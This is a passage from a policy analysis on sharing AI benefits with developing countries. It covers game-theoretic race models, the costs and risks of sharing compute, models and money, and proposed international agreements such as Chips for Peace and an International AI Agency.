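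The example also assumes a fixed division of the gains. Members-only access creates a joint gain of 6, of which the country gets 2 and the frontier state gets 4. The country could hold out for nearly 4 more, or the frontier state could demand nearly 2 back. The side that can more easily do without the deal will probably get the larger share.

If the ten countries bargain as a bloc, their threat to stay out may be less credible. A single country can credibly refuse to join without a reward because joining would leave it 3 worse off. If all ten joined together, each would gain 6 even without a reward, so the frontier state may doubt that they would stay out. But the frontier state would lose 60 if they did.

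Domestic politics could also stop a deal that benefits both countries overall. In the frontier AI state, a few companies may pay for the access while the whole population gets the extra safety, and those companies will lobby harder than the population. In the developing country, the president may get credit for signing the deal while the regulator has to pay for inspectors out of its existing budget.

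When two frontier AI states compete to offer a country access, the outcome depends on what they want. If they mostly want safety, and the country's commitments protect both of them, each might leave the other to pay for the access. If they mostly want influence, each may drop its safety conditions to make its offer more attractive. The published American and Chinese terms contain no safety conditions for recipients, which looks more like the second case.

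### Sharing with a rival in a race

The discussion so far has assumed that sharing does not change the recipient's chances of overtaking the frontier state. If it does, both states may become more reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race between two states to be first to deploy a technology that brings a decisive military or political advantage.

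Each of the two states has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in each period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. Both states can see both levels, and they choose at the same time whether to wait or deploy. Deploying a more capable version improves a state's chance of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both. A state at level 1 has only a version it barely understands. A state at level 2 can choose between its most powerful version and a weaker one that it understands better. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster.

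The state that wins the race gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and a disaster gives both states −1. Stafford and colleagues call *e* the enmity between the states and set it between 0 and 1, so that each would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

Suppose both states are at level 2 and plan to wait until they reach level 3. Each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is *e*/2. Let *s* be the chance that deploying the weaker version ends the race immediately, through victory or disaster, and let *d* be the chance of disaster. Deploying now removes a share *s* of the expected loss but adds *d*, so a state gains from deploying if *s* × *e*/2 is greater than *d*. If enmity (*e*) is 0.6 and *s* is 0.2, a state will deploy if the risk of disaster is below 6%.

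Now suppose one state has fallen behind to level 1. It will probably lose if it waits, so its expected loss is closer to *e* than to *e*/2. With the same numbers, it may accept a disaster risk of up to almost 12%. The only version it has is also more dangerous, so a laggard with a real chance of winning can be the most reckless participant.

The effect of a narrower gap therefore depends on the level of enmity and the quality of the laggard's technology. If enmity is moderate or the technology is poor, the laggard waits, and the risk of disaster rises when it catches up. If enmity is high and the technology works fairly well, the laggard gambles, and the risk falls when it catches up because it can then compete with a safer version. Stafford and colleagues find that the risk is often lowest when the laggard is too far behind to have much chance even if it cuts corners.

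The states in this model cannot share anything, but we can use it to consider the effects of sharing. Sharing technology raises the laggard's knowledge or makes the version it can already deploy more effective. Dennis and colleagues infer that this could draw a laggard into a race it would otherwise avoid. Sharing proceeds, such as part of the winner's profits, makes losing less bad and so lowers enmity, *e*. If *e* falls from 0.6 to 0.3 in the calculation above, the maximum risk the laggard will take falls from almost 12% to almost 6%. In the model, lower enmity never raises the risk of disaster, but sharing technology can raise or lower it.

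Even sharing safety research can raise the risk of disaster. In one case that Stafford and colleagues compute, with enmity at 0.3, the laggard waits if the most powerful version of its technology has a disaster risk slightly above 17% and deploys it if the risk is slightly below. A small safety improvement can therefore lead the laggard to deploy a technology it would otherwise have held back, and so increase the overall risk. A large enough improvement still lowers the risk, and small ones are more likely to help when enmity is high, because the states are then deploying their riskiest versions anyway.

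Sharing proceeds carries its own risk that the leader will stop paying. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leader shares some of its older discoveries and the laggard gives up research towards the most powerful technology. If the leader pays in cash instead, the gap between them grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

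Exchanging access for safety commitments benefits both sides only under some conditions. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both sides cooperate if the laggard is two discoveries behind the leader. If the laggard is only one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader prefers not to share. In other cases, only payments work. Sharing proceeds therefore seems less likely to lead to a race if the laggard believes the money will keep coming, but sharing technology can be the better choice if the laggard doubts this.

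### Countries too far behind to race

Most developing countries are not in this race. An AI diagnostic tool in a Senegalese hospital doesn't bring Senegal noticeably closer to a decisive strategic advantage. In the race model of Stafford and colleagues, a laggard with almost no chance of winning stays out, and a little more knowledge wouldn't change that. The danger of intensifying a race is therefore a weak reason to refuse most developing countries access to AI, although misuse may still be a good reason to withhold some models.

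The argument is stronger for India, which could become a serious competitor, and for technology that might leak to a serious competitor. Advanced chips sent to Malaysia won't make Malaysia a serious competitor, but they could narrow the gap between the United States and China if they end up in Chinese data centres. A frontier AI state should therefore consider both who receives the technology and where it could go next.

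Being far behind also takes away some of a country's bargaining power. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader shares partly because the laggard might otherwise overtake it. It may also share with a distant laggard if it fears accidents in the laggard's own research. But Senegal can't credibly threaten to build a dangerous frontier model next year, so it has to offer something else, such as enforcing export controls or denying criminals a safe place to operate. The 6 in the invented example stands for benefits of this kind.

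Countries outside the AI race would still suffer if it ended in disaster. Stafford and colleagues conclude that helping the leader get further ahead or helping the laggard catch up may be worse for middle powers than reducing enmity between the two, or using rewards and penalties to discourage both from deploying a risky technology. Developing countries that host data centres could try a version of this by granting land and power only to companies that accept safety commitments. This would reverse the exchange, since the frontier companies would be the ones making commitments. But a host that acted alone might lose the data centre to a neighbour, so the hosts would have to overcome free-riding among themselves.

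## What could frontier AI states share, and at what cost and risk?

Dennis and colleagues sort what frontier AI states could share into three groups: resources for building AI, access to finished AI systems, and money earned from AI. Sharing money adds least to the risk of misuse, but it is the hardest to persuade anyone to do. Access is often cheap to share, and companies already provide a lot of it for their own reasons. Sharing resources could do the most for a country that wants its own AI industry, but a frontier AI state might not want to share them for that same reason.

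### Resources for building AI

Compute is the most flexible of these resources because developers can use it to train new models, adapt existing ones or run applications. Africa is especially short of it. UNDP's *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power* reports a cloud computing penetration rate of 15% in Africa, compared with 71% in Europe.

Many governments already share compute at home. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, they provide chips, give out vouchers for private cloud services, or let researchers use public supercomputers. Frontier AI states could do the same abroad. Dennis and colleagues suggest subsidising cloud time for chosen developers or setting up a shared pool, much as several states pooled resources for particle physics at CERN. A shared pool would need rules for who gets to use it, and *AI Systems as Digital Public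 Goods* (2026) recommends giving priority to public-interest projects, with published criteria and independent review.

The cost of sharing computing power depends on what recipients want to do with it. If an hour on one advanced chip costs $2, a pool of a thousand chips costs about $17.5 million a year, which a large aid agency could afford. But *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* estimates that training one large language model costs up to $300–400 million, about twenty times as much. The pool could therefore support many projects that adapt existing models, but hardly any that train large ones.

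Pooling chips may also slow frontier companies' research, an effect the budget doesn't include. Chips are scarce, so putting some in the pool leaves fewer for these companies. People who think frontier AI is moving too fast would count the slowdown as an advantage.

Donors have reason to prefer cloud time to donated chips because they can increase, reduce or end it at any time. That control is the main drawback for recipients. *Unlocking AI Capacity in Low-and Middle-Income Countries (LMICs)* (2025), from the T20, a network of think tanks that advises the G20, observes that most such countries start with donor-funded cloud services, often from abroad, and that calls for their own infrastructure grow as they gain experience. One compromise is to ensure that users can move their programs to another provider. A country that lost its subsidy would then need other funding, but it wouldn't have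 to rebuild its systems.

*Bridging the Compute Divide* (2025), from a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, introduces a Global Alliance for Computational Power that would learn from Gavi, through which donors subsidise bulk purchases of vaccines for poorer countries. Bulk buying could work for compute too, but chipmakers can't quickly raise output to meet a large new order, because a single company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that advanced chips require. Somebody would also have to pay to replace the chips when they fall behind after a few years, whereas a vaccinated child stays protected for longer.

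The G20 is a plausible place to negotiate a larger scheme, because the United States, China, India, Brazil and Indonesia all belong to it. On 2 September 2026 its innovation ministers issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies that covered pro-innovation policy and workforce development, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Three weeks later, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Equitable Compute Cooperation and the Role of the G20*. Agreement on a larger scheme would be difficult because the United States is unlikely to fund a pool that gives Chinese developers its best chips, and China is unlikely to approve one that excludes those developers. Members might more easily agree to fund cloud time for poorer countries. They would also have to agree on a goal, and speakers at a Duke University event noted that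 there is still no shared long-term vision of fair access to compute.

Developing countries can also share compute. India plans to offer more than 38,000 AI chips as public infrastructure and has proposed a shared-access platform called Maitri, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026).

Compute is of little use without engineers. A frontier AI state can fund university partnerships, training centres and research grants for far less than a large data centre costs. But the people trained may leave. In 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there, and Dennis and colleagues note that leading companies pay some top researchers over $1 million a year. If four in five people trained with aid money move to the donor country, its companies may gain more than the recipient does. Grants that pay for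 research jobs in the recipient country should help it more than courses alone.

Data is more complicated because developing countries have some of the data that frontier companies want. The largest known training sets contain more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), equivalent to about 128 million books, but leading models still work best in English. Frontier AI states could pay for open datasets in neglected languages, as the Canadian company Cohere did with its Aya project. Speakers of a language such as Yoruba could also license recordings to AI developers through a data trust and receive a percentage of the revenue from the resulting products. Companies would lose part of their revenue this way, and would presumably resist if they could get similar recordings free.

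Training methods are the least promising resource to share. Companies treat them as some of their most valuable secrets, and nobody can take them back after publication. They are also most useful to developers who already have chips and engineers, so a published breakthrough would probably help a Chinese laboratory much more than one in Malawi. Methods that need less data are an exception, because leading companies also want them and they could help small developers compete.

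Each resource is of little use without the others. Suppose a laboratory in Nairobi has enough compute to train ten models a year, enough engineers for three and enough good data for one. It can train only one model a year until it gets more data, even if its compute doubles. With more data, it could train up to three. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of AI in science, warns against treating compute as the only bottleneck, since some engineering know-how probably spreads only when people move. This is a good reason to plan funding for the resources together, as Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026) propose for compute, data and algorithms in *Financing the AI Triad*.

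People also need to be online to use the laboratory's products, but only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend that frontier AI states start by funding digital infrastructure. Fibre-optic cables are useful even if AI disappoints, and they are harder to misuse than frontier models.

### Access and what it costs

Most people can benefit from an AI system without building one, but at full price the best systems are about as unaffordable in poor countries as they were two years ago. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues calculated that a year's subscription at $20 a month took 21% of $1,145, which was then the upper limit on average income for a low-income country. The World Bank's upper limit for middle-income countries has since risen by 2.6%. If the low-income limit has risen in proportion, it is now about $1,175, and the subscription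 takes 20% of that. Average income in most low-income countries is below the limit, so the share is usually higher.

Cheaper subscriptions have done more than rising incomes to make AI affordable. In January 2025, no leading developer set its prices by local income. That August, OpenAI began selling a more limited plan, ChatGPT Go, in India for 399 rupees a month, or about $4.50. In January 2026, it extended the plan worldwide, at $8 a month in the United States.

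| Monthly price | Yearly cost | Share of income at about $1,175 a year | Share of income at $600 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $240 | 20% | 40% |
| $8 | $96 | 8% | 16% |
| $4.50 | $54 | 5% | 9% |

Even 5% of income is a lot for a family that spends most of its money on food. But a teacher or programmer in the capital may earn several times the average and could find the plan worth buying.

Access through an API has become cheaper too. Dennis and colleagues calculated that a moderate user of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who sends a million tokens a month and receives a million, would pay $18. This was about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. In October 2025 Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, which is better at programming than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same usage costs $6, which at the same incomes is 3% in India and just under 6% in Ethiopia.

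Regional pricing costs a company little if the lower price still covers the cost of running the model. A student in Lagos who would never pay $20 brings in some revenue at $4.50, and perhaps much more after she graduates. But the company loses money if customers in rich countries get the lower price by using a virtual private network to appear to be in Nigeria.

Governments of frontier AI states could subsidize chatbot subscriptions for people in developing countries. A $54 annual subscription for ten million people would cost $540 million a year. Most of the money would go to an AI company in the donor country, which would make the subsidy easier to defend there, but recipients would also get used to that company's products. Subsidies for particular uses, such as diagnosis in rural clinics, would cost less and could help people who never use a chatbot themselves.

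Export finance costs the giving state even less, because the state lends money to foreign buyers and expects most of it back. The Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised nearly $8 million for purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023, a small sum for a bank that finances aircraft. A loan makes sense if the AI system will earn or save enough to repay it. It makes less sense for a heavily indebted government that wants a tutoring service for schools, since better-taught children won't increase tax revenue for many years.

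*Open Science, Closed Models* finds that communities least able to afford their own compute have become most reliant on systems they can't inspect or run. It argues that subsidised API access lets more people take part but deepens this dependence, and that open weights and regional compute would reduce it. A developer that releases a model's weights loses some sales, and its government can no longer set conditions on access.

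### Justen's settings for controlled access

A frontier AI state has options between publishing a model's weights and withholding the model. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Michel Justen (2024) describes several settings that the United States could adjust when it shares AI with another state. It could offer a narrow model for one task or a general one, and its newest model or one that is one to three generations older. It could monitor use in real time, audit it occasionally or barely monitor it. It could also keep the ability to withdraw access, and limit how fast the model runs or how many copies run at once.

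The right settings depend on the use. The table gives two invented cases: an application that helps farmers identify crop disease, and a model that helps a regional centre in Africa defend computer networks.

| Setting | Crop-disease application | Cyber defence centre |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Narrow, for photographs of plants | General, because it must examine many kinds of software |
| Generation | Two or three generations old | The newest, since attackers may soon have an equally good one |
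| Monitoring | An occasional check for errors | Real-time, with an alert if someone attacks outside systems |
| Revocability | The country keeps a permanent copy | The developer can end access |
| Speed | No limit | Enough copies for defence, but too few to attack thousands of networks |

People most easily overlook the speed setting, which includes how many copies of the model a user can run at once. A criminal who wants to break into thousands of companies needs many copies, so limiting them could prevent a lot of harm without inconveniencing a doctor who needs one answer at a time. The limit would do less to stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious.

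Older models are safer to share, but they may not be worth much to developing countries. Justen thinks a model from an earlier generation could still be better than anything the public can use, if frontier development becomes secretive enough. But if a comparable open-weight model already exists, a developing country would have no reason to accept safety commitments in return for the old one.

Monitoring and revocability protect the giver but disadvantage the recipient. Real-time monitoring of the cyber defence centre would expose weaknesses in African networks, just as a foreign company's scan of their software would. An independent body could hold the monitoring records and pass on only those that show signs of an attack, but it would need skilled staff and the trust of both sides.

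### Money

Recipients can spend money on whatever they need most, including things unrelated to AI. For example, a government may need a water treatment plant more than chatbot subscriptions. Money is therefore often worth more to the recipient than an in-kind gift of the same price, and it can reach people who have no internet connection.

The simplest way for frontier AI states to share the gains from AI is to tax AI profits and give more foreign aid. Dennis and colleagues count only five of 31 OECD countries that exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023, so there is little reason to expect this to happen on its own. Even countries that met the target would share little of their gain from AI. If AI made a $30 trillion economy 1% larger, the country would gain $300 billion a year, and 0.7% of that is only $2.1 billion.

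Several states and companies could instead pay into a global fund, which would make grants for development or for the power lines and cables that AI needs. A common fund would save each donor from designing its own programme and might have more legitimacy than scattered donations. Its members would still have to agree on who gets the money. Equal shares for every country would favour small states, while equal shares per person would send a very large part to India. Officials may steal money paid through a government, and large direct payments to citizens could look like foreign interference.

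A group of governments could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. This would be a form of insurance for workers in developing countries, since the shares should be worth most if AI takes over a lot of human work. A 1% stake in companies worth $5 trillion would cost $50 billion. The governments could lose much of that if AI disappoints investors, and they would have a financial interest in regulating the companies weakly.

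Under the Windfall Clause, proposed by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, AI companies would commit in advance to donating part of any extraordinary profits. A company gives up little by signing while such profits seem unlikely, and a legally binding promise would be hard to abandon if the profits arrived. In the proposal's illustrative schedule, a company donates nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the portion between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the portion between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything higher.

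Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company makes a profit of $2 trillion in one year. Under the clause, it would owe nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $200 billion on the remaining $1 trillion. The total of $209 billion is about as much as the rich countries in the OECD's aid committee together gave in aid in 2024. But a company with a profit of $200 billion, which is very large by today's standards, would owe only $1 billion. The clause would therefore raise large sums only after AI had transformed the world.

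OpenAI used to have a rule with a similar effect. It capped investors' returns, at a hundred times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the caps would have gone to the non-profit that controlled the company. Dennis and colleagues noted in January 2025 that OpenAI planned to move away from this model, and in October 2025 it replaced capped returns with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

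The change gives the non-profit more money if OpenAI does fairly well but less if it does extremely well. Suppose investors' caps added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the old rule but gets $260 billion with a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the non-profit would have received $4 trillion under the old rule but gets $1.3 trillion with the stake. These figures ignore the right to extra shares and new investors who might dilute the stake. Neither arrangement reserved anything for developing countries.

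### When sharing benefits becomes sharing power

Justen distinguishes benefit sharing, which hardly affects the balance of power between giver and recipient, from power sharing, which makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the giver. Monitored access to a frontier model is an example of benefit sharing, while unmonitored access to the strongest model is an example of power sharing. Giving a country a seat in a working group on AI ethics shares little power, but giving it a vote on whether a company may release its next model shares a lot.

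Justen admits that the line between sharing benefits and sharing power is blurred. The quantity, the terms and the recipient matter as well as the thing shared. A $10 million grant is ordinary benefit sharing, but an irrevocable right to a tenth of a frontier company's profits would bring real power. Ten thousand advanced chips might let India train a competitive model, while a country without enough engineers or electricity would gain much less power from them.

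Justen draws the distinction because a state may demand power in return for a large sacrifice. If China stopped developing its most advanced AI in exchange for access to American systems, the United States could later end that access and keep the technology, leaving China with little in return. China would therefore want something that the United States couldn't take back.

Most developing countries have no frontier AI programme to give up, so benefits alone could be a fair exchange for data centre inspections or accident reporting. But technological self-determination is a form of power, because it means depending less on the provider's permission. A frontier AI state that offers only monitored, revocable access can therefore satisfy a country's desire for growth but do little to satisfy its desire for self-determination.

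### Would markets spread the benefits anyway?

Dennis and colleagues consider the objection that deliberate benefit sharing is redundant because AI will spread through the market. The evidence that ordinary AI products spread this way is strong. According to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, the price of performance at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. A government that spent several years negotiating for access to today's chatbots might be able to download a better open-weight model before the negotiations ended.

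But a lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower bill. An AI agent that works on a task for an hour can use hundreds of times as many tokens as a chatbot that answers one question. If the price falls tenfold and use rises a hundredfold, the user pays ten times as much. She may get much better results for her money, but only if she can afford the higher bill.

Price is also not the main obstacle for many people. ChatGPT has a free version, but hardly any internet users in low-income countries had taken it up by April 2025, according to World Bank figures. Poor language support, old phones, expensive mobile data and a lack of obvious uses may all have limited adoption. Cheaper subscriptions would do little about most of these, so a donor that wants to speed up adoption should probably fund local applications and internet connections first.

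Companies also have little commercial reason to share some things. Developers restrict their strongest cyber models, so the usual lag of a few months is a poor guide to when an African incident-response centre could get one. Shareholders don't normally give their profits to people in countries where their companies have no customers. Open-weight models will be released only as long as companies see an advantage in publishing them. If training costs keep rising and only two or three developers remain, those developers may stop publishing open-weight models and raise their prices.

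The objection is therefore strong against subsidies for general-purpose chatbots but much weaker against spending on infrastructure, local adaptation, access to restricted models or cash transfers.

### Misuse and safeguards

Criminals could use shared AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and governments could use it to spy on their own citizens. Sharing may also bring more competitors into a race, with the mixed effects on safety described earlier. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) treats non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities as one of three pillars of benefit sharing, along with redistribution and technology transfer. Including non-proliferation seems sensible, since developing countries could lose more from a leak than they gain from access.

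Sharing adds to the risk only if it gives someone a capability they couldn't easily get elsewhere. If a criminal can already download an equally good model, refusing a ministry access to an old one doesn't make anyone safer. Sharing what is already available on the market is therefore mostly harmless, while the most valuable offers, such as early access to the strongest models, tend to be the most dangerous. Narrow applications are a partial exception, because a tool such as a tuberculosis test can be far better than anything on the market and still be useless for cyberattacks.

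The main danger of sharing compute is that someone uses it to train a harmful model. A cloud provider can monitor customers' computing patterns for signs of high-risk training, and it can require audits and reports. These checks are harder on chips the recipient owns, unless the chips have built-in controls. A dataset of crop photographs is harmless to share, but one on dangerous viruses may not be, so its owner can remove the hazardous parts first. For training methods, the only reliable safeguard is to decide carefully whether to publish them.

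A developer that provides access through an application or API can refuse harmful requests, limit how much customers can modify the model and suspend anyone who breaks the rules. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with this kind of structured access for frontier systems. People find ways around the refusals, but the developer can correct a weakness for all users at once.

Users can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, and the developer won't know who did it. The developer therefore has to test the model before publishing it, and the tests should include attempts to retrain it for harmful purposes. It could also publish a smaller model that is good enough for translation and tutoring but not for designing weapons.

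Money carries the least risk of misuse, although a government could spend it on chips or on cameras that identify protesters. Audits can show where the money went, and direct payments to poor families avoid the problem almost entirely. A donor worried about surveillance should be equally careful with AI access, because the recipient government may itself misuse the system, and the usual checks for criminals won't catch a police ministry acting within its own country's law.

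The table matches the options to the motives Dennis and colleagues identify. The ratings are rough and assume the recipient has enough skilled people to use what it gets.

| What is shared | Growth | Self-determination | The giver's geopolitical aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and internet connections | High, but slow | Moderate, depending on who owns them | Moderate: goodwill and future customers |
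| Cloud compute | Moderate | Low, since the giver can end it | High: easy to attach conditions |
| Compute that the recipient owns | Moderate, at a high cost | High | Moderate: leverage falls after delivery |
| Training and research jobs | High if people stay | High if people stay | Moderate: professional ties |
| Data, including data trusts | Moderate | High if local people control it | Low |
| Training methods | Low without compute and data | Moderate | Low, and often harmful because rivals gain most |
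| Cheap subscriptions and API access | High for people who are online | Low | High: customers and leverage |
| Export finance | Moderate, but adds debt | Low if tied to the giver's products | High: sales for its companies |
| Open-weight models | High where people can run them | High | Mixed: more users but no control over them |
| Money | High | High if payments are reliable and unconditional | Moderate: can buy cooperation but not loyalty to a product |

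## What would each side commit to under the agreements proposed so far?

Most of the proposed agreements would require every member to regulate advanced AI. Developing countries that did so would get access to chips, AI systems or export markets. The proposals tend to be specific about the rules but vague about how much frontier AI states would share. Two would stop the United States and China from training more powerful models, and also India and Brazil from training much weaker ones.

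### What one country would do under Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies base an agreement on their control of the chip industry, where they contribute more than 90% of the value. Most other states could join if they accepted the same commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI developed or deployed on their territory, following standards that cover only catastrophic risks. The states that gain most from frontier AI would contribute to programmes that spread its benefits, especially to members in the Global South. All members would also keep high-risk models, and the chips and cloud services needed to build them, away from non-members.

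O'Keefe argues that these commitments depend on one another. Regulation burdens countries, so benefit sharing has to compensate them. Members also have to control chip exports, because a non-member that could buy the same chips without regulating their use could undercut everyone else.

Suppose Sorana, an invented country of 40 million people with an average income of $2,500 a year, decides to join. It has two large data centres and some start-ups that adapt open-weight models, but nobody there trains frontier models.

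Sorana first has to pass a law on frontier AI. Since it has no frontier developers, the law matters mostly for foreign models used there. If tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the law has to specify whether a company may offer it and with what safeguards. An app that identifies crop diseases isn't affected, because O'Keefe would leave models without dangerous capabilities to each country's own laws.

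Parliament also has to make the data centres report their largest users of computing power, require good security from anyone who holds a frontier model's weights, and ban the resale of advanced chips to non-members. The ban would probably also cover renting them large amounts of computing time.

International inspectors and officials from other members would check that Sorana was complying. O'Keefe also expects the most powerful members to use their own intelligence services, police and diplomats to look for violations, sometimes abroad. If Sorana broke the rules, the other members could expel it and cut off its supply of frontier chips and software.

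In return, Sorana could choose from several benefits: subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting them, computing capacity to run them, training, or cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to take the lead in deciding what these benefits should be, and warns that the agreement may have to compete with Chinese offers with fewer conditions.

Sorana may lose more from what it gives up than from paying for regulation. Say its regulator costs $5 million a year, and turning away Chinese customers costs its data centres and their workers $25 million. The benefits then have to be worth $30 million a year, or 75 cents per person, minus whatever the added safety is worth to Sorana. Other losses are harder to estimate in dollars. If China stayed outside the agreement and a Chinese company published an open-weight model that failed the common tests, Sorana might have to forbid its hospitals and banks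 to use the model, though criminals there could still download it. Sorana also gives up the chance to use lax rules to attract AI companies, but preventing that is one of the agreement's purposes.

O'Keefe worries that a member might receive chips and model weights and then leave the agreement with them. He therefore wants benefits that strengthen the recipient without helping it defect. Cloud access and yearly payments fit because the giver can stop them, but for the same reason they do little for Sorana's technological self-determination. A package safe enough for the givers may therefore be unattractive to a country like India, which wants its own AI industry.

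Expulsion is also less of a threat than it was in 2024, because good Chinese open-weight models are now available. An expelled Sorana could run them on the chips it already had, at least until those chips became obsolete. O'Keefe says the agreement would be seriously weakened if China built its own chip industry and stayed out of the agreement. He also admits that nobody knows whether members could verify compliance at an acceptable cost.

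### Chips for compliant countries, or certificates for regulators

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives chips an even larger role. An International AI Agency would write safety standards, monitor frontier projects and promote benefit sharing. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that complied with the agency's standards. Belfield argues that withholding chips would work as a penalty because new generations come out so quickly that nobody can stay competitive with a stockpile. The restriction would affect less than 1% of high-end chips, so people in Sorana could still buy laptops.

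To catch smugglers, manufacturers would give each advanced chip a serial number, and a registry would record the chip's owner. Later chips might be able to confirm their location, or stop working unless an outside party kept renewing its approval. Requiring renewed approval would make enforcement very strong, but a country that already fears foreign control would find it hard to accept, since a supplier's government could threaten to shut down the computers that run that country's hospitals.

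Sorana would have little say in whether any of this happened. Belfield points out that the agreement needs only a few chip producers to participate actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. None of them is a developing country. He also thinks the agency is more likely to consist of American allies than to include China.

Belfield concedes that critics may see the agreement as arrogant and as unfairly dividing states that are allowed a dangerous capability from states that aren't. He answers that American export controls on chips already exist and will probably last, so the agreement would at least give countries a way to get them loosened. The American chip rules of November 2026 strengthen his answer. Companies based in Indonesia now need a licence to import advanced chips, and their government can't remove that requirement by regulating AI well. But the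 United States imposed the requirement, so Indonesia should compare the agreement with its position before the rules.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or AI projects. National regulators would oversee the companies, and the organisation would check that each country's oversight met a minimum standard. The design borrows from the bodies that set international standards for aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. Frontier AI states should worry less about this than about foreign inspections of their companies, because fewer outsiders would see trade secrets.

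Members would enforce the standards by refusing goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they could also refuse to sell chips to those countries. After some years, a country might have to write these bans into its own laws to keep its certificate. Governments often prefer to leave the enforcement of sanctions to others. Trager and colleagues see this requirement as a solution, because a government that stopped enforcing the bans would lose its own access to the market.

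Trager and colleagues say that developing countries could join at low cost, especially if the organisation offered to monitor companies for governments without enough experts. That would help Sorana a lot, but the import ban could be expensive for its exporters. If a Soranan factory designs shirts with AI from an uncertified country, members could refuse to import the shirts, and even a factory that used only certified AI might have to prove it. A ban limited to AI products would be much easier for a poor country to accept.

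Both proposals include benefit sharing, but neither specifies how much. Belfield wants the agency to promote access, skills and computing infrastructure. Trager and colleagues would make either their proposed organisation or a separate one responsible for sharing safe AI. A French commission made more specific recommendations, which according to Belfield included a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries.

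### What recipients would need to be ready for

The December 2025 Oxford framework by Adan and colleagues starts from benefit sharing rather than control of chips. Its three pillars are redistribution, technology transfer and non-proliferation. Recipient states would first have to meet readiness requirements.

To be ready for a framework that tries to balance access with safety, a country has to be able to use what it gets and keep dangerous technology from leaking. Judging by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's proposals for the AI Impact Summit in India, preparation would include training officials and developers, building datasets in local languages, and adopting licensing rules for AI models. The Initiative also wants standards for safety, consent and inclusion from the start.

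Conditions like these make sense, but they can exclude the countries that most need help. Suppose Sorana may use a restricted cyber defence model only after it has set up a security team of 30 experts. If it can't afford to hire them, it can't use the model, even though its networks are badly defended. Donors could avoid this by paying for the team first and giving access to the model later. If a frontier AI state could decide alone, without published criteria, whether a country is ready, it could keep putting the decision off.

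*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) raises a similar problem with a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that would develop advanced AI and share it among its members. Countries often need much more than access to benefit from AI, so the Collaborative would also have to pay for education, infrastructure and local businesses. This would be expensive, and it is unclear whether such a body would be a good way to promote development. It might also have to exclude states that would use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admit only those that accept a governance regime.

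Under the Initiative's summit proposals, developing countries would give as well as receive. India could use its public supercomputers to host models in many languages, provide computing time and train developers from partner countries. Signatories to a summit declaration would commit to open-weight models and shared datasets. For technology that companies own, the Initiative suggests patent pools, in which owners license their patents together, and licences whose terms differ between countries. Both have helped to spread medicines, but they would help less with the best AI models, because a company can license its patents and still keep the weights and training methods secret.

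The framework's aims can conflict. Wiaterek and Snoeij, who co-wrote the framework, expected benefit sharing to concentrate power. Non-proliferation could add to this because the strongest models would stay with the states that already have them. Technology transfer could reduce that concentration, but only if recipients got something they could build on.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also recommends transferring technology to developing countries through "controlled" flows of compute, algorithms, data and applications. To pay for research and infrastructure, it proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. Sorana might find such a fund more reliable than a single frontier AI state, because the fund could continue if one donor left. But someone would still have to control these flows, and frontier AI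 states would probably want to do that themselves.

### Proposals that would halt frontier development

Two proposals from 2023 would restrict the frontier AI states much more severely. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose allowing only one institution in the world to develop advanced AI, a highly secure laboratory supported by many countries. The laboratory would start with models no stronger than existing ones and try to prove them safe before building anything more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that inspecting finished models is too late, because a system could become much more capable during training.

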